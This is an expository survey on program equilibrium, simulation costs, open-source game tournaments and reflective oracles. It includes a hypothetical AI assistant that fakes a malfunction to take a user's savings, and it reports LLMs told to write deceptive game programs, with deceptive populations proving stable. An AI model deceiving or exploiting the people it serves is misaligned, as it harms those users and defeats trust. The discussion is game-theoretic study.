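Each player benefits from the other's checks but has to use compute to run their own. When both programs cooperate, a player's own simulations never find a defection, so the compute produces information that never changes the program's action. CliqueBot avoids this problem because a player who removes the code comparison no longer has an exact copy of the opponent's program, and the opponent defects.

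### A mixture that survives the charge

Players whose programs search for proofs have the same incentive to stop checking. Suppose a player's payoff falls by k for each level of provability in their program's code. Players whose programs always cooperate or always defect lose nothing. A player using FairBot, which looks for one proof, loses k. A player using PrudentBot, which also needs a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector, loses 2k, because this second proof assumes that arithmetic is consistent, and that assumption is a statement about provability.

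If each player must choose one of these four programs without randomizing, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. FairBot is the best response to PrudentBot, since it gets the same cooperation with less computation. The best response to FairBot is to always cooperate, and the best response to that is to always defect.

But players can also choose a program at random. With the payoffs used in earlier sections, there is an equilibrium in which both players use these probabilities:

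| Program | Probability | Probability if k = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | k/2 | 3% |
| FairBot | 1 − 5k/6 | 95% |
| PrudentBot | k/3 | 2% |

All three programs then earn 3 − k, or 2.94 in the example. Compared with FairBot, a program that always cooperates avoids a deduction of 0.06, but loses the same amount by getting 0 instead of 3 from the 2% of opponents that are PrudentBots. PrudentBot has 0.06 more deducted than FairBot, but gains the same amount by getting 5 instead of 3 from the 3% of opponents that always cooperate. A program that always defects gets 5 from those opponents and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1.12.

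The unconditional cooperators keep more of their payoff by relying on other players' checks, but the PrudentBots make this risky by exploiting them. The PrudentBots' gains from this offset the payoff they lose by running an extra proof. Each player earns exactly what they would if both used FairBot, and the balance holds for any k up to 2/3.

A program that exploited unconditional cooperators as PrudentBot does, but lost only k from its payoff, would earn 3 and upset the balance. No such program exists in this class. To treat FairBot differently from an unconditional cooperator, it would have to rely on the fact that FairBot defects against defectors. FairBot can't prove this fact from its own axioms, so it couldn't prove that the program would cooperate with it.

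Mutual defection remains an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, players mostly defect but use FairBot with probability k/2. Both give each player only 1. Cooperation is therefore still possible under the charge, but so are these two worse equilibria.

Which of them a population would reach depends on where it starts, if programs meet at random and the more successful ones become more common. A few FairBots among many defectors rarely meet each other, so they don't gain enough to cover their charge and they die out. The cooperative mixture isn't stable. In computer simulations with slightly different payoffs and a small charge, almost every starting mixture led to a long cycle. FairBots made up nearly the whole population most of the time. Unconditional cooperators then slowly spread, PrudentBots multiplied by exploiting these cooperators, and FairBots replaced the PrudentBots. Defectors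 stayed rare throughout.

This analysis covers programs that search for proofs. A similar mixture of simulating programs would have to include a program that reliably exploits unconditional cooperators and still cooperates with FairBot. The tests discussed under random stopping show that such a program is hard to write using simulation alone.

### Paying to simulate a player who can't simulate back

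*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) avoids the regress by letting only one player simulate the other. The simulator can give up c units of payoff to learn exactly what the other player is about to do, and then plays a best response. The simulated player either doesn't know about the simulation or can't react to it.

The simulator in this model never returns cooperation when defecting would give it a higher payoff, which excludes programs like FairBot. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would defect whatever the simulation showed, so it would have no reason to give up any payoff to run a simulation. Simulation matters more in games where the best response depends on what the other player does.

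In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble to manage it. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble share a profit of $50,000. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take everything. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are:

| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts Bobble | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
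| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Alice gains by trusting Bobble only if it defects less than 20% of the time. But if she were likely to trust it, Bobble would earn more by defecting. So in every equilibrium she walks out and both get nothing.

Suppose Bobble shares enough of the assistant's code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to test what the assistant will do. Let d be the probability that Bobble defects. If Alice trusts Bobble without checking, she expects 25(1 − d) − 100d. If she pays for a simulation and trusts Bobble only when the simulation shows cooperation, she expects 25(1 − d) − 7. The two are equal when 100d = 7, so Bobble defects 7% of the time.

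If Bobble cooperates, it gets $25,000 whether or not Alice simulates it, because she trusts it either way. If it defects, it gets $150,000 when she trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it. Bobble is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when Alice trusts it blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so in equilibrium she simulates it with probability 5/6. Alice then expects $16,250 and Bobble expects $25,000.

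At other prices, the same calculation gives:

| Price of a simulation | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice expects | Bobble expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 of the time | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 of the time | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 of the time | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Alice simulates at the same rate when the cost of simulation falls. Her rate has to keep Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on her cost. The cost instead affects how often Bobble defects. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. There are finitely many threshold costs, and between neighbouring thresholds the simulator's strategy in each equilibrium stays constant while the simulated player's changes linearly with the cost.

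They also define the value of information, which is how much the simulator's expected payoff would rise if they knew the other player's action before choosing their own. If a player simulates only some of the time, this value must equal the charge for simulating. Alice keeps simulating only because Bobble sometimes defects. If Bobble were certain to cooperate, the information would be worth nothing and Alice would stop, which is also why a charge breaks the equilibrium of two FairBots.

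Alice never pays for a simulation that costs more than $20,000. Even at $7,000, the players can remain stuck in an equilibrium where she walks out without running one. If Bobble defects at least 72% of the time, the chance that a simulation will show Bobble cooperating is too small to justify spending $7,000.

### When one-sided simulation helps or harms

Kovařík and colleagues show that simulation can make both players better off in a broad class of trust games, where the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulator can't trust the other player. In other games, the effects of simulation vary.

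In a zero-sum game, only the simulator can benefit. Suppose the first player in matching pennies can pay 50 cents to simulate the second player and see their choice. The first player does so every time, wins a dollar and nets 50 cents. The second player loses a dollar every time instead of breaking even on average.

In another of their games, simulation benefits only the simulated player. Without it, this player has an action that is best whatever the simulator does, and the simulator's best response gives the simulator 2 and the simulated player 1. The simulated player would rather commit to their other action, because the simulator's best response to that one gives the simulator 1 and the simulated player 2. Simulation makes this commitment possible by letting the simulator see it, so the simulator would prefer not to be able to simulate.

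Simulation can also harm both players when cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose player 2 can stay out, leaving both with nothing, or join a project that pays each of them $4. If player 2 joins, they hide money in one of two safes. Player 1 gets one guess at the safe and takes $6 from player 2 if the guess is right. Without simulation, the guess is right half the time, so player 2 joins and expects $1, while player 1 expects $7. If player 1 can find the right safe by paying 30 cents for a simulation, player 2 joins only 10% of the time in equilibrium. Player 1's expected payoff then falls to 70 cents and player 2's to zero.

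A higher simulation cost would protect player 2 here, while a lower one helps Alice. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games whose best outcome requires simulation to cost something, but not so much that players won't use it.

### A tournament of programs that could read each other

In 2013, Alex Mennen ran a prisoner's dilemma tournament on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Under the rules in *prisoners dilemma with visible source code*, each entrant submitted one program in Scheme, a programming language. Every program played each of the others once. It received its opponent's code as input and had ten seconds to answer. A program that gave no valid answer scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if that program had defected. The highest total score won half a bitcoin, then worth about $50.

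In the discussion before the deadline, one participant posted a program called MimicBot, which works the same way as the ε-grounded FairBot that Oesterheld published five years later. Another participant suggested simulating the opponent repeatedly for 9.5 seconds and then following the majority result. If two such programs played each other, each would spend all its time on the first simulation, because that simulation would start another one.

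Mennen received 21 entries. The top three ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, using a program that defected 80% of the time, and the next two programs scored 38 and 36. Random programs are hard for an opponent to predict from a single simulated run.

Luck also played a large part. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader repeated the tournament 100 times, Sy's program came third with an average of 34.95, and the other two random programs fell to sixth and seventh.

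The highest average in the repeated runs, 37.08, went to a program that exploited the time limit. It cooperated with the three programs that always cooperated, and waited nine seconds before defecting against all the others. An opponent that simulated it twice would need 18 seconds, run out of time and get 0 instead of the 1 point from mutual defection. The delay could lower a rival's score without raising the program's own. A prize for finishing first rewards this behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* addresses this problem.

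Several entries that used simulation had a timer and defected if the opponent took too long, much like TimedCopy. One crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran simulations of its own. The program with the second-highest average, 36.15, was a version of MimicBot that also checked whether its opponent passed on its code correctly. Its author had expected many other mimics and a lot of mutual cooperation, but the program defected in every game of the official run.

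The results are therefore little evidence of how grounded programs do against each other, since few entries were suited to the mutual simulation they need. Oesterheld said on AXRP that in an early tournament of this kind, many entrants looked for particular words in the opponent's code, and the results didn't really reflect the strategic situation. Such checks were also common in the later contest that Filan entered, on the prediction market site Manifold. That contest required very short programs and disqualified any that ran too long. Some entrants wrote quite clever programs anyway, but for the rest, he thought, simple checks were better than nothing.

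Simulation worked better in a 2014 tournament in which each match lasted 100 rounds. Eleven programs took part, and the organiser ran the whole contest 1,000 times. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and tied by cooperating throughout. All three used simulations to find out whether the opponent would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. One of them spent only a few hundred milliseconds on this, so that programs simulating it would be less likely to run out of time.

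Because the matches had a fixed length, these programs could avoid the regress in a way that isn't possible in a single game. If each program simulates only later rounds, the nested simulations stop at the last round, which has no later rounds to simulate.

### Programs written by language models

People wrote all the programs in these tournaments. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, can read and write such programs.

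Their reading test uses 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public software library. A model is given a strategy's code and must predict whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time. When the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, its accuracy fell only to 84.2%, so it wasn't just relying on familiar names. Models did worse on strategies that use random numbers. The test used models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better.

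The test is simpler than predicting an opponent in a program game, because the other player is always the same unconditional cooperator. Its strategies also don't take an opponent's code as input, so the regress can't arise. Still, the results suggest that a language model could judge an opponent's program by reading it instead of running it or finding a formal proof. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other players' programs, and credits Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner with publishing the idea first.

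In the writing experiments, two copies of the model Kimi-K2 played each other over ten stages. At each stage, each copy wrote a Python program that could read the opponent's current code. The programs then played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game about collecting coins on a grid. Before writing its next program, each copy saw the opponent's last program and the results so far. Each copy was told either to maximise its own score, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, or to use deception where it helped. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

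The programs made the most use of their opponents' code in the first stage and much less afterwards. The models still responded to each other, but by rewriting their programs between stages. Another language model, acting as a judge, rated only 9.9% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only the history of moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the models may have learned such strategies from their training data.

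They then used the average payoffs to calculate which types of player would spread in a large population. In the coin game, the players that simply maximised their score took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative players was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe one program that used simulation, written for the coin game by a model instructed to deceive. The program went through its own possible moves, predicted the opponent's reply to each and chose the move with the best resulting score. To predict the replies, it assumed that the opponent would follow a simple greedy rule instead of running the opponent's code. The simulation therefore always ended after one step, but the prediction was only as accurate as the assumed rule.

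## What a reflective oracle is and why one exists

Two players who both have a halting oracle still can't predict each other in general. Fallenstein and colleagues therefore define a reflective oracle, which answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program can consult the same oracle. In borderline cases, the oracle may answer at random.

### Machines, queries and answers

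A probabilistic oracle machine is a program with two extra instructions. It can flip a coin that comes up heads with any rational probability (a fraction of whole numbers), and it can call an oracle. A query to the oracle is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine of this kind that halts with probability 1 and outputs either 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. Roughly, the oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if not.

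An oracle O is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M, running with O, outputs 1 with probability above p, then O answers 1 with certainty.
- If M, running with O, outputs 1 with probability below p, then O answers 0 with certainty.

Neither condition applies when the probability is exactly p. The oracle may then answer 1, answer 0, or choose between them at random with any probability.

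Suppose M flips a fair coin and outputs 1 on heads. A reflective oracle must answer 1 to (M, 0.49) and 0 to (M, 0.51), but it can answer (M, 0.5) either way. A program can use such answers to estimate an unknown probability by binary search, asking first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer. Ten queries narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. The search still works if the oracle gives a random answer along the way. For the fair coin, either answer at 1/2 leaves an interval with 1/2 at one end, and later answers shrink the interval towards that end. But no number of queries can establish that the probability is exactly 1/2.

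Separate calls to the oracle are independent. If a machine makes the same borderline query twice, the oracle draws a new random answer each time. A table that lists the probability of answering 1 for every pair (M, p) therefore describes an oracle completely.

The independence of the oracle's random answers matters in games. Suppose the first player in matching pennies chooses heads or tails based on the oracle's answer to some query. If the oracle gave everyone the same random answer, the second player could make the same query, learn the first player's move and win every time. With independent answers, the second player's query gives no information about the random answer the first player received.

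The definition is circular because M's behaviour depends on the oracle's answers and the correct answers depend on M's behaviour. It isn't obvious that any table of answers can meet both conditions for every query at once.

### Two machines that ask about themselves

A machine can use quining to put a query about itself. Let Contrarian be a machine that puts the query (Contrarian, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Contrarian then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, and there are three cases:

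- If 1 − x is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty. Then x = 1 and 1 − x = 0, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty. Then x = 0 and 1 − x = 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and x = 1/2 is consistent.

So every reflective oracle answers this query with 1 exactly half the time, and Contrarian outputs 1 half the time. If Contrarian's query uses another threshold p, the same reasoning gives x = 1 − p. At p = 0.3, for example, the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7 and Contrarian outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

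Let Echo be a machine that queries the oracle on (Echo, 1/2) and outputs the answer unchanged. It outputs 1 with probability x. If x is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so x = 1. If x is below 1/2, it must answer 0 with certainty, so x = 0. If x is exactly 1/2, the oracle may give any answer, including a random one that is 1 with probability 1/2. The values 0, 1/2 and 1 are therefore all consistent.

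Like two copies of Copy, Echo has more than one consistent outcome. But it halts after one call, because the oracle's answers already fix one of the consistent values.

Reflective oracles are therefore not unique. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that we can fix the oracle's answers to some queries in advance and still choose the rest to meet the two conditions. Echo consults the oracle only about itself, so each of its three consistent values belongs to some complete reflective oracle. Ten differently written versions of Echo would allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of values.

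### Why doing the opposite no longer works

Like the machine that defeats a perfect predictor, Contrarian does the opposite of what is forecast for it. But a reflective oracle can randomize between 0 and 1. As x rises from 0 to 1, Contrarian's probability of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0, so at some point it equals 1/2, where the conditions allow the oracle to answer randomly.

A machine can query the oracle several times to check whether its answers are random, but this doesn't bring back the contradiction. It only changes the probability with which the oracle must answer 1. Suppose Checker makes the query (Checker, 1/2) twice, outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. It then does the opposite of any definite answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, both answers are 1 with probability x², so Checker outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². The reasoning used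 for Contrarian shows that this must equal 1/2, so x is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If Checker makes the query ten times and outputs 0 only if all ten answers are 1, x is about 0.93.

The oracle must be allowed to answer at random when M's probability equals p. If it had to answer 0 in that case, every answer would be certain. Contrarian would then output a definite 0 or 1, and the oracle's answer about it would be wrong. Any probability even slightly above or below p still forces a definite answer.

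The oracle doesn't predict individual outputs. A program can learn that Contrarian outputs 1 half the time, but not what Contrarian will output on a particular run.

### A proof that reflective oracles exist

We can solve for x directly for a single machine such as Contrarian, but a full reflective oracle has to be right about infinitely many machines, many of which query the oracle about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one exists by starting with arbitrary tables and defining what it means to correct them.

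A candidate consists of two tables of numbers from 0 to 1. The answer table lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each pair (M, p). The output table lists a number for each machine, meant to be the probability that the machine outputs 1. In most candidates, these numbers are wrong and the tables contradict each other.

A machine's description includes the contents of its memory, so a machine that has run for one step counts as a new machine with its own entry in the output table. The corrections therefore only have to look one step ahead.

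In the corrected answer table, the answer probability is 1 if M's entry in the old output table is larger than p, and 0 if it is smaller. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 counts as a correction.

The correction to M's entry in the output table depends on M's next step:

- If M halts and outputs 1, the new entry is 1. If it halts and outputs 0, the new entry is 0.
- If M carries out an ordinary step and becomes machine N, the new entry is the old entry for N.
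- If M flips a coin, the new entry is the average of the old entries for the two machines it could become, weighted by the coin's probabilities.
- If M calls the oracle, the new entry is the same kind of average, with weights from the old answer table.

Because some entries are free, a candidate can have many corrections. A fixed point is a candidate that is one of its own corrections.

Repeating the corrections may never lead to a fixed point. If the answer to (Contrarian, 1/2) and the output entry for Contrarian both start at 1, the first correction gives 1 and 0, the next gives 0 and 0, then 0 and 1, and then 1 and 1 again. The values repeat every four steps, like the reasoning of Holmes and Moriarty. A fixed point exists, with both entries at 1/2, but the corrections never reach it.

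A fixed-point theorem shows that a reflective oracle exists without finding one. The simplest case is a continuous function whose inputs and outputs are all numbers from 0 to 1. Its graph starts on or above the diagonal line where output equals input, and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line somewhere. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 theorem covers points with several coordinates and maps that assign a set to each point. Nash used it in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist. A candidate oracle has infinitely many coordinates, one for each table entry, so the proof uses a generalisation that Ky Fan published in 1952.

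Benja Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015), a forum post written while the definition was being developed, states this theorem's conditions on the space of candidates, the set of corrections for each candidate, and how corrections behave in the limit.

The space of candidates must be non-empty, convex and compact. Convex means that any weighted average of two candidates is also a candidate, which holds because averaging numbers from 0 to 1 gives numbers from 0 to 1. Compact means that every infinite sequence of candidates contains a subsequence in which each entry approaches a limit, and that these limits also form a candidate. Without compactness, there may be no fixed point. For example, on the numbers from 0 to 1, the function that moves every number halfway towards 1 has 1 as its only fixed point, so it has none if we remove 1.

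Each candidate's set of corrections must also be non-empty, convex and compact. The rules always allow at least one correction. Each entry is either fixed or free to take any value from 0 to 1, so an average of two corrections is also a correction. The proof needs random answers here because if the oracle had to answer borderline queries deterministically, with 0 or 1, the average of those two corrections, 1/2, would not be allowed.

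The map must have a closed graph, meaning that if a sequence of candidates and a sequence of their corrections both converge, the limit of the corrections is a correction of the limit of the candidates. The rules for the output table use only averages, which carry over to limits. For the answer table, if M's output entry approaches a number above p, the entries are eventually all above p, so the corrected answers are eventually all 1 and their limit is 1, as required. The same argument works below p. If the limit is exactly p, every answer is allowed. Cole Wyeth noted in a comment on the post that sequences are enough for this test because the tables have only countably many entries.

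Fan's theorem therefore gives a fixed point, whose answer table defines an oracle. To show that this oracle is reflective, we run any machine M with it. Applying the one-step rules T times shows that M's output entry is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that M outputs 0 within T steps.

Suppose that in each round a machine outputs 1 with probability 1/4, outputs 0 with probability 1/4 and otherwise continues. After ten rounds, these bounds put its entry between 0.4995 and 0.5005. For any machine that halts with probability 1, the bounds converge to a single number as T grows, so the entry is the machine's probability of outputting 1. The rules for the answer table are then exactly the two conditions in the definition.

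The same proof works when some of the oracle's answers are fixed in advance. If every correction leaves those answers unchanged, the conditions of Fan's theorem still hold.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes this proof as non-constructive, since it shows that a fixed point exists without giving a way to find one. The paper also constructs a reflective oracle that a computer can approximate in stages.

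### A simpler proof for finitely many queries

Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof for some finite sets of queries. They turn the queries into a game and read the oracle's answers from a Nash equilibrium.

Let n be the number of queries in the set. The machines in these queries may consult the oracle only about queries in the same set, and each may make at most B calls in a run. Both restrictions must hold whatever the oracle answers. Each query has one main player, B copying players and B auxiliary players, so the game has n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, 0 and 1.

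Each query (M, p) has a main player, and the probability that this player chooses 1 will be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query. The player gets a payoff of p for choosing 0, and its expected payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that M outputs 1 when the copying players' actions serve as the oracle's answers. An equilibrium therefore satisfies the conditions for a reflective oracle, because the main player chooses 1 if that probability is above p, chooses 0 if it is below p, and can randomise only if the two are equal.

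The copying players give a machine independent answers when it makes the same query several times. A single player takes only one action, so it would give the same answer to every call. Copying players also let a machine ask about itself without the main player's choice directly changing the payoff for choosing 1.

Each copying player has to choose 1 with the same probability as its main player. The payoffs enforce this through a variant of matching pennies:

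- The copying player gets 1 for choosing the same action as its auxiliary player, and otherwise gets 0.
- The auxiliary player gets 1 for choosing the same action as the main player when the copying player doesn't, and otherwise gets 0.

Let s be the probability that the main player chooses 1, and c the probability that the copying player does. The auxiliary player expects s(1 − c) from choosing 1 and (1 − s)c from choosing 0. If c is below s, choosing 1 is better, so the auxiliary player always chooses 1 and the copying player matches it. But then c is 1, which can't be below s. If c is above s, the auxiliary and copying players both always choose 0. But then c is 0, which can't be above s. So c must equal s in every equilibrium.

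For the query (Checker, 1/2), n is 1 and B is 2, so there are five players. The main player gets 1/2 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 0 if both copying players choose 1, and 1 otherwise. If the main player and both copying players each choose 1 with probability x, the main player's expected payoff from choosing 1 is 1 − x², and x is again about 0.71 at equilibrium. Ten queries with at most three calls each would need 70 players.

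Nash's theorem guarantees that the game has an equilibrium, and any method for finding equilibria will find answers for the oracle. The answer for Checker is 1/√2, which is irrational, so a method that works with fractions can only approximate it.

The full existence theorem also covers machines that this proof does not. For example, a machine might pick another machine at random from all possible ones and ask the oracle about it, so no finite set contains every query it could make. Conversely, players who use a reflective oracle to choose their actions play a Nash equilibrium.

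### Machines that may run forever

So far, a query could only be about a machine that halts with probability 1. To include other machines, Fallenstein and colleagues change the second condition so that the oracle must answer 0 if M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. If M always halts with output 0 or 1, this is the same as requiring the answer 0 when M outputs 1 with probability below p.

Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. The oracle must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.8. Neither condition applies to thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8.

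Researchers have defined the oracle's behaviour in this middle range in two ways. Leike and colleagues let it give any answer there, including a random one. Wyeth and colleagues require a single cutoff q between 0.5 and 0.8. The oracle answers 1 for every threshold below q and 0 for every threshold above it, and it may answer at random only at q itself. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) also uses a single cutoff.

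The cutoff divides the probability of running forever between the two outputs. If q is 0.6, the oracle treats the machine as if it output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, adding 0.1 of the missing 0.3 to output 1 and 0.2 to output 0. A program can find q by repeated halving, as before. Under the looser definition, repeated halving can end at different numbers on different runs, so Leike and colleagues use the average.

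The existence proof needs no change for a machine that may run forever. The bounds on that machine's output entry don't narrow to a single number. In the example, they leave a range from 0.5 to 0.8, and the cutoff is the fixed point's entry within that range.

These cutoffs are another reason reflective oracles aren't unique. A machine that never halts can have any cutoff from 0 to 1, and two such machines can have different cutoffs. The oracle may therefore give the same answers about a machine that runs forever as about one that flips a fair coin and halts.

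An earlier version of the oracle answered 0 to every query about a machine that could fail to halt with some oracle. This made it awkward to define a predictor that considers every possible program, since many programs never halt. *Multibit reflective oracles* avoids this difficulty by letting the oracle fill in the missing probabilities. Jessica Taylor describes the change in *Forum Digest* (2015), a summary of the early work.

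The predictor can't test which programs run forever and leave them out, because a program could run the same test on itself and do the opposite of what the test predicts.

### More than two outputs

If a game has more than two actions, each action can be written as a string of bits. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, 0 could stand for rock, 10 for paper and 11 for scissors. A program can ask for the probability that the first bit is 1, and then the probability that the second bit is 1 given the first. Taylor's summary notes that an oracle for single bits is therefore enough for longer outputs.

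Wyeth and colleagues instead define the oracle directly for any finite set of outputs. Each query also names an output, and the question is whether the machine produces it with probability above p. For every machine and input, each output must have a cutoff that is at least the machine's actual probability of producing it, and the cutoffs must add up to 1.

Because the cutoffs must total 1, the oracle can't use the missing probability more than once. Suppose a program plays rock with probability 0.5, plays paper with probability 0.2 and runs forever with probability 0.3. Without the requirement, the oracle could add the whole 0.3 to each action, giving cutoffs of 0.8 for rock, 0.5 for paper and 0.3 for scissors, a total of 1.6. With the requirement, the cutoffs could be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Wyeth and colleagues use single cutoffs because the looser definition is hard to extend beyond two outputs.

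The existence proof still works when each number in the output table is replaced with a list of probabilities that add up to 1. An average of two such lists also adds up to 1, so the space of candidates is still convex. It is also still compact, and the rest of the proof works as before, one output at a time.

Players in the same game may also have different sets of actions. Wyeth and colleagues keep a single oracle and require the cutoffs to add up to 1 within each player's set of actions. Separate oracles for each player wouldn't work, because each oracle would have to answer questions about programs that use the others. If a program outputs an action that belongs to another player, the oracle treats this like running forever and divides the probability of that output among the player's own actions.

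## Players that consult a reflective oracle in a one-shot game

A program that simulates its opponent may start an endless chain of simulations. If it stops at random, it gets only a sample of what the opponent might do. Fallenstein and colleagues build a player that avoids both problems by asking a reflective oracle one question and using the answer as its move.

### How the player chooses

The player has a model of its surroundings, a program W that simulates everything relevant and returns the outcome. The other players are pieces of code in W, treated like any other part of the surroundings, and W can consult the oracle because those players do. If the player isn't sure whom it faces, W first picks one of the possibilities at random, using the probabilities the player assigns to them.

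The player follows causal decision theory, which judges an action by the effects it causes. Let W(a) be the same program with the player's own action replaced by a and everything else left alone. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1, and rescale the payoffs so that they lie between 0 and 1. The player then uses a machine E, which works as follows:

1. Run W(1) and W(0) once each, and call the resulting payoffs u(1) and u(0).
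2. Output 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

The player never runs E. It puts the query (E, 1/2) to the oracle and takes the answer as its action.

E's overall probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected payoff, and below 1/2 exactly when action 0 does. A reflective oracle must answer 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the player always picks a best action. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, which does not affect the player's expected payoff.

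Suppose action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. Dividing by 20 gives payoffs of 1 and 0.75, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers 0, so the player takes action 0 and gets $20. A single run of E would output 1, the wrong action, more than a third of the time, but the oracle's answer depends on the exact probability.

When two such players meet, the first player's E runs a world that contains the second player. The second player's program queries the oracle about its own machine and stops without running that machine, so no further simulation starts. Each machine still refers to the other, and programmers can write such a pair by quining.

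If there are more than two actions, the player compares action 0 with action 1, then the chosen action with action 2, and so on. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, the oracle could select rock or paper with equal probability, then select scissors over that action with probability 1/3, so that the player plays each action with probability 1/3.

A player could instead use the oracle to estimate each action's expected payoff and choose the action with the highest. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this doesn't deal with ties. No number of queries can establish that two payoffs are exactly equal, so a program that waits for a difference to appear may run forever. Ties can't be ignored, because a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between the actions it mixes. A fixed rule such as "show heads if the payoffs are equal" would also fail, since the opponent could exploit it.

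### Equilibrium in every game

Suppose every player in a game chooses this way. Player i has a machine Eᵢ and chooses action 1 with probability sᵢ, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (Eᵢ, 1/2). Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the players' queries.

The proof compares the two definitions for each player:

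- If action 1 is better for player i, a Nash equilibrium requires sᵢ = 1. In this case Eᵢ outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so a reflective oracle must also answer 1 with certainty.
- If action 0 is better, both definitions require sᵢ = 0.
- If the actions are equally good, both definitions allow any value of sᵢ.

Since reflective oracles exist, players of this kind always have an equilibrium to play. The theorem covers any finite game whose payoffs are fractions.

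Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. We can construct this oracle by fixing the answers to the players' queries at the equilibrium probabilities. These answers are correct by the equivalence above. The existence theorem lets us choose all the oracle's other answers so that they are correct too. Those other answers can't affect the players' queries, because each Eᵢ consults the oracle only about the other players' machines.

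The players' own programs contain no coin flips. When they play a mixed strategy, the randomness comes from the oracle's answers to borderline queries.

### Matching pennies and the train to Dover

In matching pennies, let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0, and let action 1 be heads. The players show heads with probabilities h₁ and h₂. Heads is worth h₂ to the first player and tails 1 − h₂, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability h₂. The second player wants the coins to differ, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − h₁.

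If h₁ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 to the second player. Then h₂ would be 0, E₁ would never output 1, and h₁ would have to be 0, a contradiction. If h₁ were below 1/2, the same reasoning would force it to be 1, also a contradiction. So h₁ is 1/2. The oracle can give the first player a random answer only if E₁ outputs 1 exactly half the time, so h₂ is 1/2 as well.

Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to self-ratification, a condition from earlier work on causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if it still looks best after the player learns they will take it. If the players predict each other accurately, flipping a fair coin passes this test, but showing heads fails it for the first player, because the decision is evidence that the second player will show tails.

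A player can also use the oracle when its opponent might not. Suppose the first player thinks there is a 30% chance that it faces a broken machine that always shows heads, and a 70% chance that it faces the usual second player, who knows whom it is playing. E₁ then outputs 1 with probability 0.3 + 0.7h₂. The only consistent answers are h₁ = 1/2 and h₂ = 2/7. The second player exploits the first player's suspicion of the machine by showing tails more often, up to the point where the first player again considers heads and tails equally likely.

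In the chase between Holmes and Moriarty, programs that respond to one simulated move go to Dover half the time and so do not play the equilibrium, but players that consult the oracle do. Let action 1 be Dover, and let m and h be the probabilities that Moriarty and Holmes go there. Moriarty's payoffs of 100, 0 and −50 are rescaled to 1, 1/3 and 0, and Holmes's payoff is 1 minus Moriarty's rescaled payoff.

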